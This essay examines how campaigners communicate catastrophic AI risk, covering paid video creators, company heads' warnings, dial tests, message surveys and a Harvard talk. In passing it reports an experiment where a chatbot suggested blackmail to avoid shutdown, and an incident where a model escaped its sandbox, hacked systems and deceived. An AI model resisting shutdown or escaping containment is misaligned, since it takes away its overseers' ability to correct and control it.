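A month before the declaration, the institute began an advertising campaign in five states, with a budget of up to $8 million. The campaign aimed to take the debate "out of Washington and Silicon Valley", according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). The people the institute quoted at the launch included Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She can speak about that harm with an authority no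 researcher has, but that authority does not extend to whether AI might escape human control.

The institute has also funded work closer to the vaccine trials' use of trusted intermediaries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) announces a programme to give pastors, imams and religious educators practical tools for helping their communities with AI's risks. Unlike most signers of a national statement, a pastor knows his congregation and will have to answer its questions the following week.

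### Paid creators

Safety groups have also turned to people who make videos for a living. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes this as a change of strategy, after a decade in which wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded the research group Palisade, decided there was now plenty of research but too few people explaining it to the public.

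ControlAI, a British campaign group, worked with creators to reach more people. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, described a "massive awareness gap with the public" and said that people now get much of their information from creators. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output in that time was about AI's effects on society.

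View counts show that a message reached people, but not that anyone believed it. Reach still matters when the alternative is 8,000 views in two years. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", although he takes the other side seriously. A presenter his viewers like introduced them to the subject, but he didn't endorse ControlAI's central claim.

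Creators also have to compete for attention. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper. It then got 10 million views. Viewers who later thought the new title oversold the experiment might trust his next video less. They might also blame the groups that fund such videos, whether or not those groups paid for this one.

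### Warnings from the people who build AI

Company heads are the oddest of these messengers, because few manufacturers warn the public about their own products. Altman said that the bad outcome would be "lights-out for all of us" while his own company was racing to develop the technology. Such a warning looks like a statement against interest, which should make it unusually persuasive.

Critics think the warnings serve the companies. A commentator in Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reads the warnings of Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a pitch to investors. On this reading, people with money will feel they have to invest if they believe AI is about to transform everything and make a handful of people rich.

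The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Donald Trump accuse safety advocates of promoting regulation that will favour Anthropic. Anthropic's founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, and some of its early money came from the AI safety movement's biggest donors. The company responds that every AI developer, including itself, needs more scrutiny. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he sees a real risk that many of them are "too cozy" with those companies. Several of the accusers would themselves gain from weaker rules.

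This argument can affect a listener who hasn't decided which side is right. Suppose she is 30% confident that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and thinks there is a 30% chance that a company head is honest. Nobody has a record of predicting such catastrophes, so she thinks an honest company head would judge the matter correctly only 70% of the time. If she thinks no dishonest company head would gain from issuing a warning, hearing one should raise her confidence to 50%. If she thinks half of the dishonest ones would gain, it should rise only to 35%. Critics can therefore remove most of the warning's effect by convincing her that company heads gain from it, without addressing whether AI is dangerous.

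The executives' conduct further weakens their warnings. The Czech doctors who recommended a vaccine had mostly taken it themselves, whereas executives who warn about superintelligence are still trying to build it. They may sincerely believe that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first, but someone who doesn't already trust them can more easily conclude that they don't mean what they say.

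### Two rounds of dial tests

The research firm Engagious came closest to testing company heads as messengers. It ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

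The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, named after an AI company, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

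The result suggests, but does not establish, that evidence can persuade people when a speaker they distrust cannot. These were focus groups, which are normally small, and Engagious does not report how many people took part or how far the dials moved. The second script also differed in other ways. It acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which did much better. No one heard the incident and the executives' warnings together, or heard the same warning from someone else. The tests therefore can't show whether conservatives objected to these three men or would have dismissed an unsupported warning from anyone.

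The company heads persuaded the liberals but not the conservatives, which is also the reverse of what trust surveys would predict, since Democrats have less confidence in technology companies than Republicans do. Perhaps people who suspect an industry take its warnings as an admission. Or the liberals may have been more worried about AI to begin with, as Democrats are in polls, and so found the warning easier to believe. Either way, a campaigner could not have picked the right speaker from surveys of whom each party trusts.

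The choice of speaker seems less urgent given that participants in the first round supported all six policies Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives distrusted regulation in general but were more receptive to particular measures.

### Which harms move people to act

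Larger studies have compared warnings about different harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans to find which messages would do most to get them to act, for example by contacting a representative or signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times.

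Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons did well mainly with Trump voters and the oldest participants. Within the two leading themes, stating a concrete risk worked better than appealing to consensus or telling a story, which is slight evidence against consensus messages.

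These forced choices produce a reliable ranking, since people saw each message about 3,500 times. But a message can rank last and still persuade people, and the study didn't test persuasion. It had no comparison group and didn't ask participants whether a message had changed their views. Three messages are also too few to represent everything one could say about a theme. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and existential risk might have done better with other wording.

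Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological explanations for the result: people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them. The researchers also cite studies going back to the 1940s in which conversations with respected members of a community influenced voters more than the mass media did. Those studies are a reason to test whether the speaker matters, but the researchers did not attribute their own messages to any speaker.

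Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 people in early 2026. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Manifund), promised to measure real actions as well as intentions, because polls showed wide concern about AI but few people acted on it. *The data center fight is going global* (ZNetwork), an article from the group, reports that of the 11 arguments tested, those about AI's environmental impact made people most willing to act and those about extinction least willing. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, adds that the participants were British adults and that over a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

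This design is better than ranking messages because random assignment can show how an argument affects its readers. The gap between the top and bottom of the index is probably real. The order in between is less certain, because an even split would have left only about 300 people for each argument. If a quarter of each group signed a petition, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about seven percentage points. The researchers also found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, but they did not assign people to be angry, and people already inclined to act may have been more likely to get angry.

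The two studies had similar results for extinction but different results for jobs, which ranked first in the United States and well behind environmental harm in Britain. The American study did not include an environmental theme, so jobs were not ranked against one. The countries and methods also differed. Campaigners should be wary of applying either ranking in other countries.

Warnings of extinction might also suit politicians but not the public. The same essay credits ControlAI's small team with winning public support from over a hundred British parliamentarians by warning of catastrophic risk. It also cites experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. This result is compatible with the rankings, since a message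 can make people more worried about a danger and still be the least likely to get them to sign anything.

### A talk at Harvard

An audience that spends an hour with one speaker hears much more than a single message. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. He then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the same survey before and after the event.

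Kestin and Soares report that the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look larger. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer. Nine of the 15 who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

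The talk may well have persuaded some newcomers, but the study can't establish how many. It had no comparison group, and people who had just spent an hour with Soares may have felt some pressure to agree. They had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them already agreed with the 2023 statement. Distrustful people presumably didn't attend. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk, although the two researchers acknowledge most of the other limitations.

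### Whether the messenger is the obstacle

No published randomized trial seems to have given people the same warning about catastrophic AI risk from different speakers. The message studies varied the harm described, the Harvard survey covered one speaker on one evening, and the dial tests replaced speakers with an incident. Alsan and Eichmeyer's flu experiment would be easy to adapt, for example by having the same actors read one script as a company engineer, a professor and a pastor.

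Two studies come close to a direct test. When Brodeur and colleagues told Americans how much electricity AI might use, the version attributed to scientists raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by 7.6 points on a 200-point scale. The average effect of the scientist and news versions was 5.4 points, and the two did not differ significantly. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for beneficial uses of AI. Scientists' opinions can influence what people think about AI, at least when the message is positive.

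No direct test exists, so campaigners can reasonably disagree about how much their choice of speakers has held them back. Janet Oganah, a Kenyan-born creator in the Frame Fellowship whose audience is about 70% women, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". She said her followers might not otherwise hear from this community at all. Her argument about reach is strong, and the view counts support it.

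It is less clear that people who do hear the warnings reject them because the speakers are different from themselves. In July 2023, two months after researchers and company heads signed the extinction statement, a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters found that 70% agreed with it. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% did. The polls differ in timing and method, but if people discounted the warning mainly because it came from an educated elite, Harvard students should have been among the least likely to discount it.

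Agreeing with a sentence in a poll takes little effort, and the same voters may never think about it again. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A pastor or a union official might be able to move it up that list, but they would have to make people who already agree care more. The vaccine trials provide little evidence about whether a trusted speaker can do that, because they tried to change the minds of people who were reluctant.
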